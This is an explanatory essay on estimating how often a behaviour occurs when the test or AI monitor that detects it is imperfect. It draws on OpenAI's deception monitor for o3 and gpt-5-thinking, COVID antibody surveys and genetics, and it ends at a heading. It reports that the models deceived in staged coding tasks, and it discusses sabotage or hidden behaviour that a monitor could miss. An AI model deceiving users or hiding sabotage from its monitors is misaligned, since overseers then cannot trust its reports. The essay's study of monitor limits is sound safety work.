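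That extreme case is unlikely. OpenAI also put both models in situations designed to provoke deception. In coding tasks with an obstacle the model could not remove, o3 deceived in 47% of responses and gpt-5-thinking in 17%. When the researchers disabled the browsing tools, the rates were 61% and 11%. Differences that large would remain even if the false positive rate were several percentage points, so they support OpenAI's conclusion that deception fell, though they don't show how often either model deceives ordinary users.

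Two further uncertainties affect the estimates for real use. OpenAI counted flagged responses but described its validation cases as conversations, and error rates measured on conversations may not hold for responses. Its definition of deception also includes both relatively minor and more concerning types. If the monitor catches some types more easily than others, its recall depends on the proportion of each type.

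### The Santa Clara antibody study

A dispute over a COVID-19 study involved the same arithmetic. In April 2020, Bendavid and colleagues tested 3,330 volunteers in Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies to the coronavirus, and 50 (1.5%) tested positive. The first version of the study used calibration data in which the test detected 130 of 157 known positive samples and wrongly flagged 3 of 371 known negative ones.

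Three in 371 is a false positive rate of 0.8%, which would produce about 27 false positives among the volunteers and leave about 23 true positives. But a false positive rate of 1.5% would explain all 50 positives, and a test with that rate would still flag three or fewer of 371 negative samples about one time in five. The calibration data were therefore too few to rule out the possibility that almost nobody in the sample had been infected.

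The research team had nevertheless reported a much higher prevalence with a narrow interval. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (Baxter, 2020) quotes the team's estimate for one set of calibration data as 2.75%, with a 95% interval of 2.01% to 3.49%. The estimate was well above 1.5% because the team had reweighted the volunteers to match the county's population. Giving more weight to volunteers from under-represented groups raised the 50 positives to the equivalent of 94. The interval was narrow partly because the team used the delta method, which assumes that the estimate roughly follows a bell curve around its central value. That assumption is poor with only two or three false positives.

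*Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity and Sensitivity* (Cai, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2020) develops an interval that doesn't need it. For each possible prevalence, the method simulates surveys and calibration studies under every combination of flag rate, sensitivity and false positive rate that implies it and that the data don't already exclude. A prevalence stays in the interval if at least one combination makes the actual results reasonably likely. Ioannidis and Bendavid, two of the paper's four authors, had also worked on the Santa Clara study.

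The team meanwhile collected more calibration data, bringing the total to 16 false positives among 3,324 negative samples. The table shows the results of the exact method with and without the added data, and of Baxter's Bayesian method with two priors. Baxter used slightly different calibration data, with two false positives among 401 negative samples.

| Method | Negative samples | Unweighted prevalence (95% interval) | Weighted prevalence (95% interval) |
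|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, first calibration data | 371 | 0.85% (0 to 2.06%) | 2.80% (0.29% to 5.17%) |
| Exact, enlarged calibration data | 3,324 | 1.24% (0.68% to 1.87%) | 2.87% (1.39% to 5.28%) |
| Bayesian, all false positive rates equally likely beforehand | 401 | | 1.89% (0.09% to 3.51%) |
| Bayesian, prior centred on a false positive rate of 1% | 401 | | 2.17% (0.27% to 3.63%) |

The weighted intervals in the first two rows are approximate because the weights are. Even so, the extra negative samples are clearly why the unweighted interval no longer includes zero, since no more volunteers were tested.

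In Baxter's first analysis, the probability curve for the prevalence had two peaks, one around 2% and one at zero. Every false positive rate above 1.5% makes zero the best-fitting prevalence, so all those rates add probability to the peak at zero. With the second prior, which favours low false positive rates, that peak almost disappeared.

Some of that second peak comes from how Baxter combined the evidence. He weighted each possible false positive rate using only the calibration data, although the survey is also evidence about that rate. A rate of 3% would have produced about 100 positives, and there were only 50. Using both sources to estimate the false positive rate removes the separate peak at zero, but leaves a long tail towards zero. Baxter's main criticism still stands, because the delta method missed that tail.

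The disagreement continued after the calibration data were enlarged. The 3,324 negative samples came from several sources, and pooling them means assuming that the test had the same false positive rate in all of them and in Santa Clara. Cai and colleagues pooled the samples for illustration, and reported that methods which allowed for differences gave similar results. They also argued that the real false positive rate may have been lower than the calibration data suggested, because most of the false positives collected during the pandemic were probably from people who had been infected, and many of the older ones were from patients with unusual conditions.

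In a blog post of May 2020, *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study*, the statistician Andrew Gelman gave a wider interval for the infection rate, 0.3% to 2.4%, than the study's 0.7% to 1.8%. He attributed most of the difference to the possibility that the test's accuracy varied between laboratories. Gelman and Carpenter (2020) set out the approach in full in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*. Their hierarchical model treats the error rates in different experiments as related but not identical, so a thousand samples from one laboratory are weaker evidence of the error rate in another than a pooled analysis would assume. They also warned that correcting for people choosing to take part requires strong assumptions. If people who had recently been ill were keener to volunteer, reweighting by known characteristics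 such as sex would not remove the bias.

The uncertainty is even greater for a single volunteer who tested positive. The central estimates imply that 47% of the positives were correct on the first calibration data and 68% on the enlarged data. *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* considered all plausible prevalences and error rates, and found predictive values that spanned nearly the whole range from 0 to 100%.

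### Ranges that more testing cannot narrow

The economists Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari use partial identification for such problems. The analyst chooses defensible assumptions, such as a range for the false positive rate, and calculates every prevalence that would remain possible even with unlimited data. The range of 0 to 2.5% for gpt-5-thinking is an example. Running the monitor on more responses would not narrow this range, because the false positive rate would still be unknown.

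A confidence interval measures uncertainty due to limited samples. Cai and colleagues' interval also reflects uncertainty about the test's error rates, since it covers every combination of rates that the calibration data allow. They note that its width would not shrink to zero however many volunteers the researchers tested. More calibration samples would narrow it, but only on the assumption that the test has the same error rates on those samples as on the volunteers. An analyst who doubts that assumption has to set limits on the error rates by judgement, and extra calibration samples then help only if they justify tighter limits.

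The Santa Clara figures show how such bounds work. *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* uses a range of 0.2% to 1.2% for the false positive rate and 64.2% to 91.0% for sensitivity. The Rogan-Gladen estimate is lowest when both are at the top of their ranges and highest when both are at the bottom. If 1.5% of people test positive, the bounds are therefore:

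lowest prevalence = (1.5% − 1.2%) / (91.0% − 1.2%) = 0.3%

highest prevalence = (1.5% − 0.2%) / (64.2% − 0.2%) = 2.0%

These limits are close to Gelman's interval, but they mean something different. If the assumed ranges are certain, the true prevalence must lie within the limits, and the limits don't show which values between them are more likely. Here the ranges are 95% intervals from a Bayesian analysis, so the true prevalence could still lie outside the limits.

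*Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) combines partial identification with confidence sets and finds that the Santa Clara study was inconclusive. The result was the same for any sensitivity between 80% and 95%, but it depended heavily on the false positive rate. The paper calculates two confidence sets and favours one partly because common sense rules out a prevalence of zero in the county. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on knowledge from outside the survey.

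### Checking random samples by hand

When people can determine the truth by examining a case, the developer can avoid assumptions about error rates by auditing the results. Reviewers label a random sample of the flagged cases and another of the unflagged ones. The prevalence is then:

prevalence = flag rate × real share of flagged cases + (1 − flag rate) × real share of unflagged cases

The first sample measures the PPV directly. In OpenAI's case, checking 500 random flagged responses from gpt-5-thinking would give the PPV to within about four or five percentage points, which is enough to distinguish between the three values in the table (91%, 51% and 7%). If the PPV were 51%, at least 1.1% of all responses would be deceptive, whatever the monitor's recall.

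Measuring what the test missed is much harder. In the running example, reviewers could read all 10,089 flagged transcripts and find the 90 real instances. If they then read 500 of the 989,911 unflagged transcripts and found nothing, up to 0.6% of the unflagged transcripts could still contain the behaviour, by the rule of three. That is about 5,900 missed cases, when the real number is 10. The monitor's sensitivity could therefore be anything from 1.5% to 100%.

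To show that the monitor missed no more than 10 cases, reviewers would have to read about 297,000 transcripts and find no cases among them. If the monitor had missed 10, a sample that large would contain three of them on average, so reviewers would probably find at least one. If the monitor gives each transcript a score, reviewers can read a larger share of those just below the threshold and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. This saves work if the missed cases score higher than most harmless transcripts, but it does little for cases with very low scores.

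Reviewers make mistakes too, and each one matters a lot when a small sample represents a large group. If they wrongly label one of the 500 unflagged transcripts as dangerous, the estimate rises by about 1,980 missed cases. Human labels can be less reliable than they look. The GPT-5 system card reports that people agreed with a different AI grader, which looked for factual errors, on only 75% of claims. OpenAI examined the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more errors than the people did.

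An audit's results also apply only to the population it sampled, because PPV changes with prevalence. If 5% of OpenAI's internal dataset was deceptive, an audit of o3 would find that 79% of its flagged responses and 0.8% of its unflagged ones were deceptive. Applying those percentages to gpt-5-thinking would give a prevalence of 2.4% instead of 1.3%.

### Correcting the rates that AI judges report

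OpenAI's monitor is one example of LLM-as-a-judge, the use of a language model to grade other models' output. Many evaluations report the share of answers that the judge approves or flags as if it were the true share. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) instead apply the Rogan-Gladen estimator in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They measure the judge's sensitivity and false positive rate on a calibration set labelled by people, put both rates into the formula, and compute a confidence interval that allows for the limited size of the calibration and test sets. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists the same estimator as "noisy hypothesis testing".

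In simulations by Lee and colleagues, the judge approved 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. Its raw score was too high when a model's true accuracy was below 75% and too low when it was above. Confidence intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, while the corrected intervals did about 95% of the time. The correction also removed most of the bias when GPT-4.1-mini judged real comparisons between chatbots. However, the intervals were wide, spanning 18 to 27 percentage points.

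The correction needs human labels, which could instead be used to estimate the true rate directly. Lee and colleagues compared this with using the same number of labels to calibrate a judge that then grades unlimited answers. On the chatbot comparisons, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough to give a more precise estimate than the labels alone. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to do so.

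For rare behaviour the standard is far stricter. If a judge is equally accurate on real and harmless cases, their formula implies that it is worth using only if its error rate is lower than the prevalence, which means below about 1% at a prevalence of 1% and below about 0.01% at a prevalence of 0.01%. This assumes that the labelled cases are a random sample. Finding extra real instances to label doesn't help much, because most of the uncertainty comes from the harmless cases.

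Prediction-powered inference uses the labels differently. It starts with the rate that people found in the labelled sample, then adjusts it according to how the judge's flag rate on that sample compares with its flag rate on all the cases:

estimate = rate in labelled sample + λ × (judge's flag rate on all cases − judge's flag rate on labelled sample)

Suppose people find the behaviour in 3% of a random sample. The judge flags 6% of that sample but only 5% of all cases, which suggests that the sample happened to contain more than its share of suspicious cases. With λ = 1, the original version of the method, the estimate falls to 2%. A later version, PPI++, chooses λ to minimise the variance. With λ = 0.5 the estimate would be 2.5%, and with λ = 0 the judge would have no influence. Fiedler (2026) explains in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that when the judge is poor, PPI++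 gives it little weight and falls back on the human labels, while the Rogan-Gladen estimator divides by a number close to zero and becomes erratic. According to Fiedler, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found PPI++ more precise than Rogan-Gladen for yes-or-no judgements.

PPI++ does not solve the problem of rare behaviour either. For the monitor in the running example, the best λ is about 0.009, and using the monitor's flags would reduce the variance of the estimate by less than 1% compared with using the human labels alone. At a prevalence of 0.01%, a random sample of 1,000 labelled transcripts would usually contain no real instances.

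The two methods also rest on different assumptions. Prediction-powered inference needs the labelled sample to resemble the cases under study, including in its prevalence. When Lee and colleagues simulated calibration sets whose prevalence differed from that of the test set, prediction-powered inference became biased but the Rogan-Gladen estimator did not. The Rogan-Gladen estimator needs the judge's error rates to be the same in the labelled sample and the cases under study. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it to correct GPT-5.4's judgements of whether pairs from different peer reviews were similar. The calibration set contained no pairs in which both reviewers were human, so the researchers had to assume that GPT-5.4 was equally accurate on those, which they called "a plausible but untested assumption".

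Fiedler tested what happens when one model's calibration data are used to correct another's scores. He compared two small language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on multiple-choice questions with known answers, using two AI judges. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the judges' raw scores put it about 12 points behind. With shared calibration data, the Rogan-Gladen estimator put it 22 points behind with one judge and 33 with the other, and the confidence intervals excluded any advantage for Gemma. The judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's, and the correction magnified the resulting error. With separate calibration data, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were too wide to be useful. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but made its lead about three times too large.

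Poor judges were only part of the cause. In mathematics, the judges were better and their accuracy did not differ significantly between the two models. The models were almost equally good there, but the shared correction still put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind, with intervals that excluded zero. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model and weakening the conclusion when those rates are high or differ between models.

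The comparison between o3 and gpt-5-thinking has the same weakness, because OpenAI published a single precision figure and a single recall figure for both models. If the monitor's false positive rate was two percentage points higher on o3's responses than on gpt-5-thinking's, most of the apparent difference of about three points would disappear. Separate audits of each model's flagged responses would show whether this happened.

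Prevalence is also hard to estimate when a judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge for agents that carry out transactions. The judge caught only about 20% of the known kinds of failure, and in one batch it reported a failure rate of 0%. Without independent human labels, according to the paper, such a result places no limit on the true rate, because a judge that never flags anything would also report 0%. A developer who knows the judge's sensitivity can set a limit. If there are no flags in 1,000 independent cases, the rule of three puts the flag rate below 0.3%, and a sensitivity of 20% then puts the prevalence below 1.5%. But the sensitivity must be measured in the same unit as the flag rate. The paper's 20% doesn't meet this condition, because it refers to kinds of failure, whereas the judge's failure rate counts individual turns.

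## What does one positive mean while prevalence is uncertain?

Prevalence estimates are often ranges, but a reviewer with one flagged case needs a single probability that the flag is correct. The reviewer can still calculate it with Bayes' rule if they state how likely each possible prevalence is.

### One positive on its own

Suppose the developer in the running example knows the monitor's error rates exactly but is unsure of the prevalence. The developer thinks there is a 90% chance that it is 0.001% and a 10% chance that it is 1%.

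At any given prevalence, the chance that a transcript contains the behaviour and gets a flag is the sensitivity times the prevalence. The sensitivity is the same whichever prevalence is right, so averaging over the possibilities gives the sensitivity times the average prevalence. False flags work the same way. If m is the average of the developer's beliefs about prevalence, then:

probability that the flag is correct = (sensitivity × m) / [sensitivity × m + false positive rate × (1 − m)]

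This is the ordinary formula for PPV with m in place of the prevalence. Here m is 0.9 × 0.001% + 0.1 × 1%, or 0.1009%, and the flag has an 8.3% chance of being correct. The spread of the developer's beliefs doesn't affect the answer for a single case, so a developer who was certain that the prevalence was 0.1009% would also get 8.3%.

One flag raises the probability that prevalence is 1% rather than 0.001% from 10% to 17.3%, because the monitor flags 1.89% of transcripts at the higher prevalence and only 1.00% at the lower. The PPV is 47.6% at the higher prevalence and 0.09% at the lower, so averaging the two with weights of 17.3% and 82.7% gives 8.3%, the same result as the formula. It would be a mistake to use the original weights of 10% and 90%, which give 4.8%, because they don't take the flag into account. It would also be a mistake to use only the PPV at the most likely prevalence,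 0.001%.

About 99% of m comes from the possibility that the prevalence is 1%, which the developer thinks has only a 10% chance of being true. Lowering that 10% to 1% would cut the chance that the flag is correct from 8.3% to 1.0%. Replacing the other possible prevalence, 0.001%, with zero would change almost nothing.

Someone with no idea of the prevalence might use a uniform prior, which treats every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely and has an average of 50%. A single flag from the monitor would then be 98.9% likely to be correct, compared with 0.9% at the true prevalence of 0.01%. A uniform prior doesn't suit anyone who expects the behaviour to be rare, because it gives a 99% chance that more than one transcript in 100 contains the behaviour.

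Another option is to treat each tenfold range as equally likely, so that a prevalence between 0.01% and 0.1% has the same probability as one between 0.1% and 1%. If the possible values run from 0.001% to 1%, the average prevalence is 0.14% and the flag has a 12% chance of being correct. Extending the range down to one in a billion lowers that chance only to 5%, but extending it up to 100% raises it to 90%. The upper limit therefore needs the most justification.

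A one-off system such as a new AI model may have no comparable results to learn from, so the calculation cannot be refined further. A monitor that reads many transcripts produces more evidence.

### Learning from the other results

Suppose the monitor reads 1,000 transcripts. It would flag about 10 on average if the prevalence is 0.001%, and about 19 if it is 1%. The number of flags therefore helps show which prevalence is right.

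If F is the flag rate, the probability of exactly k flags is proportional to F^k × (1 − F)^(1,000 − k). For 10 flags, dividing this quantity at a prevalence of 1% by the same quantity at 0.001% gives:

(1.89% / 1.00089%)^10 × (98.11% / 98.99911%)^990 = 576 × 0.000132 = 0.076

The prior odds on the higher prevalence were 1 to 9. Multiplying them by 0.076 gives odds of 0.0085 to 1, or a probability of 0.84%. The probability that each flag is correct is then 0.84% × 47.6% + 99.16% × 0.09%, or about 0.5%.

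For 19 flags, the ratio is about 25 instead of 0.076. The odds that the higher prevalence is the true one rise to 2.8 to 1 (a probability of 74%), and each flag has a 35% chance of being correct.

| Flags in 1,000 transcripts | Probability that prevalence is 1% | Probability that each flag is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| 14 | 10% | 4.9% |
| 19 | 74% | 35% |
| 25 | 99% | 47% |

So the same flag from the same monitor can be 0.5% or 47% likely to be correct, depending on how many other transcripts the monitor flagged. Fourteen flags are about equally likely at either prevalence, so they barely change the developer's estimate of prevalence.

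If the monitor flags 19 transcripts and each has a 35% chance of being real, there are probably either about nine real instances (if the prevalence is 1%) or none (if it is 0.001%), rather than the six or seven that 35% would suggest. The flags all depend on the same unknown prevalence, so checking one of them changes the probability for the rest. If a reviewer finds that one of the 19 is false, the chance for each of the others falls to 28%. If the monitor had flagged only 10 and a reviewer confirmed one of them, the chance for each of the other nine would rise from 0.5% to 39%.

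These results depend heavily on the false positive rate. Suppose the developer thinks it is equally likely to be 1% or 1.9%, whatever the prevalence. For a single flag, the developer can use the average rate, 1.45%, and the chance that the flag is correct falls from 8.3% to 5.9%. If 19 of 1,000 transcripts are flagged, the chance that each flag is correct falls from 35% to 5%, because a false positive rate of 1.9% would produce about 19 flags even if there were no real instances.

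A veterinary example shows how much the other results can matter. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* (Lewis and Torgerson, 2012) describes a calculation based on a British court case. A farm in an area where bovine tuberculosis is rare has 118 cattle, and one tests positive on a skin test. The Rogan-Gladen estimator, which corrects for the skin test's error rates, gives an estimated prevalence of 0.96% in the herd. One of the other 117 animals then tests positive on a blood test with a sensitivity of 90.9% and a specificity of 96.5%. At a prevalence of 0.96%, this animal has a 20% chance of being infected.

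That calculation treats the 0.96% as known, though it rests on one positive skin test. A healthy herd of that size would produce at least one false positive on the skin test about 11% of the time. If a vet thinks there is an even chance that the herd is free of the disease, the average prevalence is 0.48% and the animal's chance of infection is 11%. The 116 negative blood tests lower that chance to about 6%. A healthy herd would produce about four false positives on the blood test, so a single positive among 117 animals is about 2.2 times as likely in a healthy herd as in one with a prevalence of 0.96%.

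### Beta priors

Beliefs about prevalence usually cover more than two possible values. Statisticians often describe them with a beta distribution, a curve over the range from 0 to 100% with two parameters, a and b. It can be read as the evidence from checking a + b cases and finding a real ones, and its average is a / (a + b). If a reviewer then checks n more cases without error and finds x real ones, the parameters become a + x and b + n − x. The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1).

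With an imperfect test, nobody knows how many of the flagged cases are real, and the error rates may be uncertain too. In *Bayesian Estimation of Disease Prevalence and the Parameters of Diagnostic Tests*, Joseph, Gyorkos and Coupal (1995) assign beta priors to the prevalence, the sensitivity and the specificity. A computer starts from guesses for all three and uses them to draw a plausible number of real cases among the positives and among the negatives. It then treats those numbers as known, draws new values for the prevalence and the error rates, and repeats the cycle 20,000 times. The collected values show how probable each possible prevalence and PPV is.

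Joseph and colleagues applied this to tests for Strongyloides, a parasitic worm, in 162 Cambodian refugees who had arrived in Montreal. A stool examination was positive for 25% of them and a blood test for 77%. Experts put the blood test's sensitivity between 65% and 95% and its specificity between 35% and 100%. With a uniform prior on prevalence, the blood test alone gave a median prevalence of 80% and a 95% interval from 23% to 99%. The median PPV was 91%, with an interval from 18% to 100%. Treating the sensitivity as exactly 80% and the specificity as exactly 70% would have narrowed the prevalence interval to 78%–99%.

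Combining both tests narrowed the interval for the prevalence to 52% to 91%. Widening every prior range for the error rates by 10 percentage points moved the lower end to 41%. That change is modest, but the infection was common, and the choice of prior matters far more when real cases are few.

The next table applies four priors to the running example's monitor, again assuming its error rates are known exactly. It gives the probability that a flag is correct when the flag is the only evidence, and when the monitor has flagged 10 or 19 of 1,000 transcripts.

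| Prior on prevalence | Average prevalence | One flag alone | Each of 10 flags | Each of 19 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% or 1%, as above | 0.10% | 8.3% | 0.5% | 35% |
| Beta(1, 999) | 0.10% | 8.3% | 7% | 13% |
| Beta(1, 9,999) | 0.01% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 98.9% | 22% | 48% |

The two-value prior and Beta(1, 999) have almost the same average, so they give almost the same result for a single flag. Their results for a batch differ because the chance of a prevalence above 1% is only about one in 23,000 under Beta(1, 999), which implies that most of the extra flags among the 19 are due to luck. Beta(1, 9,999) is equivalent to having already checked 10,000 cases, so the results from an imperfect monitor on 1,000 transcripts barely change it.

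Under the uniform prior, each of 10 flags has a 22% chance of being correct, even though false flags alone would account for all 10. More data would reduce the prior's influence. If the monitor read a million transcripts and flagged 10,089, the uniform prior would give each flag about a 1.2% chance of being correct, close to the true PPV of 0.9%. But an estimate this close requires knowing the false positive rate almost exactly. When people don't agree on the priors, Joseph and colleagues recommend reporting results for a range of them.

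### Estimating accuracy without verified cases

One test gives only one observed figure, the flag rate, but three quantities are unknown (the prevalence, the sensitivity and the false positive rate). Priors supply the missing information. Latent class models draw more of it from the data by using the results of several tests on the same cases. "Latent" refers to the true status of each case, which nobody observes.

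Two tests sort cases into four groups: those flagged by both, by neither, by only the first or by only the second. Because the total is fixed, the four counts give three independent figures per population. Hui and Walter (1980) showed in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* that two populations with different prevalences are enough to estimate the tests' error rates, provided each test has the same error rates in both.

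| Design | Unknowns | Independent figures |
|---|---|---|
| One test, one population | 3 | 1 |
| Two tests, one population | 5 | 3 |
| Two tests, two populations | 6 | 6 |
| Three tests, one population | 7 | 7 |

The count works only if the tests make their errors independently. The share of cases that both tests flag is then:

prevalence × sensitivity 1 × sensitivity 2 + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate 1 × false positive rate 2

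The product of two small false positive rates is tiny, so under the model nearly all cases flagged by both tests are real. Hui and Walter's example compares two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the Tine, in a school district and a sanatorium. In the school district, 14 of 555 people tested positive on both. The estimated false positive rates were 0.7% for the Mantoux and 1.6% for the Tine, so only about 0.06 people would be expected to get false positives on both. The estimated prevalence was 2.7%. At that prevalence, the estimates, made without verifying any cases, imply a PPV of 80% for the Mantoux and 63% for the Tine.

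The estimated false negative rates, 3.4% and 3.1%, were close to the 3.0% and 3.3% found in another study of 362 patients with proven tuberculosis. Because all those patients had the disease, they could not be used to check the false positive rates, which matter most when a disease is rare. Hui and Walter thought it reasonable to assume independent errors for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but the Mantoux and the Tine are both skin tests. If something harmless made people react to both, some of the 14 would be false positives that the model counts as true positives.

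This failure can be drastic when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a developer runs three monitors on a million transcripts. The behaviour occurs in 100 of them, and another 10,000 are fiction about that behaviour. Each monitor flags 90% of both groups and 0.1% of the remaining transcripts, and the monitors err independently within each group. Each monitor then has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, as in the running example. A latent class model fits the results perfectly with two classes, one containing both the fiction and the real instances, and the other containing the remaining transcripts. If the developer takes the first class to be the behaviour, the estimated prevalence is 1.01%, the estimated false positive rate is 0.1% and the estimated PPV is 90%, when the real PPV is 0.9%. More transcripts wouldn't reveal the error, because the model already fits.

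Studies of medical tests have found errors of this kind on a smaller scale. In *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) simulated five tests on 500 people, half of whom had the disease. When the tests' errors were related but the model treated them as independent, its estimates of sensitivity and specificity were biased, and its 95% intervals contained the true values too rarely. Tests can err together because they work the same way, mild cases are hard for all of them to detect, or another infection triggers several of them. Keddie and colleagues recommend allowing for dependence even when researchers are unsure it exists, since doing so reduced precision only slightly in their simulations.

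Allowing for tests that err together adds unknowns, though. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, note that the data may then not determine a unique answer, so the analyst has to fix some values or supply priors. In an example by Lewis and Torgerson with three tests on 200 subjects, the estimated prevalence was 36.2% when the model allowed two of the tests to err together among the diseased, and 18.3% when it treated all three as independent. Lewis and Torgerson also note that very few studies have compared such models with the truth. In one that did, the model estimated the prevalence at 42% when it was 54%, and overestimated the tests' accuracy.

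Independence is especially doubtful when the tests are language models. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) argues that language models share training data, benchmarks and alignment methods, so their errors can be related in any way. Without independence, a panel of them gives only bounds on the prevalence. Using two populations, as Hui and Walter did, is also a problem, because an AI judge's error rates can depend on the records it reads and so may differ from one agent to another (*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, 2026).

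A developer can also ask one judge the same question many times. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) fits a latent class model to the repeated answers and allows for the correlation between them. On a benchmark called VerifyBench, the smallest language model it tested accepted 78.6% of the items it should have rejected and rejected 12.2% of those it should have accepted. A majority vote over that model's answers would accept most of the bad items. The latent class model requires only that the judge accept good items more often than bad ones. However, a judge that misinterprets an item may give the same wrong answer every time, and the repeated answers alone can't distinguish this from a correct answer.

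### The local false discovery rate

Genetics offers a case in which the false positive rate comes from theory and the rest from the batch. Efron (2008), in *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model*, describes a study that compared the activity of 6,033 genes in 52 men with prostate cancer and 50 healthy men. Each gene gets a score. If a gene has no connection with the cancer, theory predicts that its score follows a standard bell curve centred on zero. The local false discovery rate is the probability that a gene with a given score has no connection:

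local false discovery rate = (share of unconnected genes × how common the score is among them) / how common the score is among all genes

This is Bayes' rule again, and one minus the result is the probability that a gene with that score is a real finding. Researchers can get the denominator by counting the genes with that score, so they don't need a prior or an estimate of sensitivity for it. In the prostate study, 17 genes scored between 3.1 and 3.3. Efron estimated that 93% of all the genes were unconnected, and that would put 2.68 unconnected genes in that range. About 16% of the 17 are therefore false findings. A smoothed version of the estimate gives 24%. Statisticians call the approach empirical Bayes, because the batch provides much of the information that would otherwise come from a prior.

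The same shortcut works for the monitor. Among 1,000 transcripts that are nearly all harmless, it should make about 10 false flags. If it makes 19 flags, about 10 of them are false and 47% are correct, which is close to the 48% from the uniform prior. The estimate is rough with only 1,000 transcripts, because the number of false flags varies by about three through chance. Efron had thousands of genes, and the 17 in his example far exceeded the 2.68 expected.

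Estimating the share of unconnected genes still requires an assumption, because a connected gene can have the same score as an unconnected one. In *Empirical Bayes Analysis of a Microarray Experiment*, an earlier study of 6,810 genes exposed to radiation, Efron, Tibshirani and colleagues (2001) could only put an upper limit of 81.1% on the share that radiation had not affected. The exact share made little difference to the clearest findings. With 81.1%, 127 genes had at least a 90% probability of being affected, and with the most cautious value, 100%, 106 did. The exact share matters even less for a rare behaviour, because the harmless share is already close to 100%.

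An error in the expected number of false positives does much more damage. Efron re-examined a study that compared tumours from women with one of two breast cancer mutations. A standard procedure that aims to keep false findings to 10% of the list identified 107 genes when it used the theoretical bell curve. But the scores near zero, which should come mostly from unconnected genes, were more spread out than the theory predicted. When Efron fitted the curve to those central scores instead, the procedure identified no genes. In a study of HIV, the central scores were less spread out than predicted, and the same change raised the number of findings from 22 to 180. Related measurements can cause such departures from the theory, as can unrecorded differences between patients. Efron argues in his *Rejoinder* (2008) that correlation between results leaves false discovery rates relatively unbiased,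 but the rates can still be wrong if the curve for the harmless cases is wrong.

A batch can also show that real cases exist without showing which ones they are. If 93% of the genes in the prostate study were unconnected, about 422 were connected, but only 51 genes had a local false discovery rate of 20% or less. Most of the connected genes had ordinary scores, similar to those of far more unconnected genes.

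PPV is an average over every case above the threshold, so a case that only just exceeds it is usually less likely to be real than the PPV suggests. In the prostate data, a gene exactly at an extreme cutoff was about twice as likely to be a false positive as the average gene beyond it.

Even a score-specific figure gives every gene with the same score the same probability, which is reasonable only if the researchers know nothing else that distinguishes those genes. In Efron's example, 90% of the genes in a batch are unconnected, and one gene has a local false discovery rate of 40%. If researchers had already thought that gene had an even chance of being connected, the probability that it is a false finding falls to 6.9%.

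## What can be said about a behaviour too rare to turn up in testing?

When a monitor reads n cases and flags none, the rule of three limits its flag rate to about 3/n. Dividing by the sensitivity gives the limit on prevalence, with 95% confidence:

highest prevalence = 3 / (n × sensitivity)

The possibility of false positives doesn't weaken this limit, since they could only have added flags. The table shows the limit for a monitor that has checked ten million transcripts and flagged none.

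| Sensitivity | Highest prevalence | Real instances in ten million transcripts at that prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 3 million | 3 |
| 50% | 1 in 1.7 million | 6 |
| 10% | 1 in 330,000 | 30 |
| 1% | 1 in 33,000 | 300 |
| 0 | no limit | no limit |

The last column equals 3 divided by the sensitivity, regardless of the number of transcripts. Checking more transcripts lowers the limit on prevalence, but a monitor that catches 1% of instances could have missed about 300 instances whether it has checked a hundred thousand transcripts or ten million.

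A developer can measure sensitivity on staged instances. If the monitor catches all 50 of them, its sensitivity to instances of that kind is above about 94%, again by the rule of three, but a model that tried to hide its behaviour might be much harder to catch. If the developer knows nothing about the sensitivity and treats every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the upper limit on the behaviour's rate rises from 3/n to about 20/n. If there is more than a 5% chance that the monitor can't recognise the behaviour at all, a clean record sets no limit with 95% confidence, because the monitor would have more than a 5% chance of flagging nothing even if every transcript contained the behaviour.

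Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model sometimes sabotages its work, and a 20% chance that the monitor couldn't recognise the sabotage. Even an unlimited number of clean transcripts would rule out only sabotage that the monitor can recognise. The probability of sabotage would fall from 10% to 2 in 92, or about 2.2%. To lower it further, the developer would need better evidence about the monitor.

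### The lowest rate a grader can measure

When a test does raise flags, uncertainty about the false positive rate sets another limit. Suppose an AI grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of about 0.01%, and the developer wants to know whether 0.001% of responses contain some behaviour. That prevalence would raise the flag rate from 0.01% to 0.0109%, but so would a slightly higher false positive rate. To distinguish the two, the developer needs a standard error for the false positive rate of no more than about half the difference. That takes about five million verified harmless responses, and estimating the flag rate takes a sample at least as large. In practice, a developer can seldom use a grader to measure a prevalence far below the grader's false positive rate.

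A stricter threshold makes it possible to measure rarer behaviour, but it usually also lowers the grader's sensitivity, so a result of no flags sets a weaker upper limit on how often the behaviour occurs.

### OpenAI's internal coding agents

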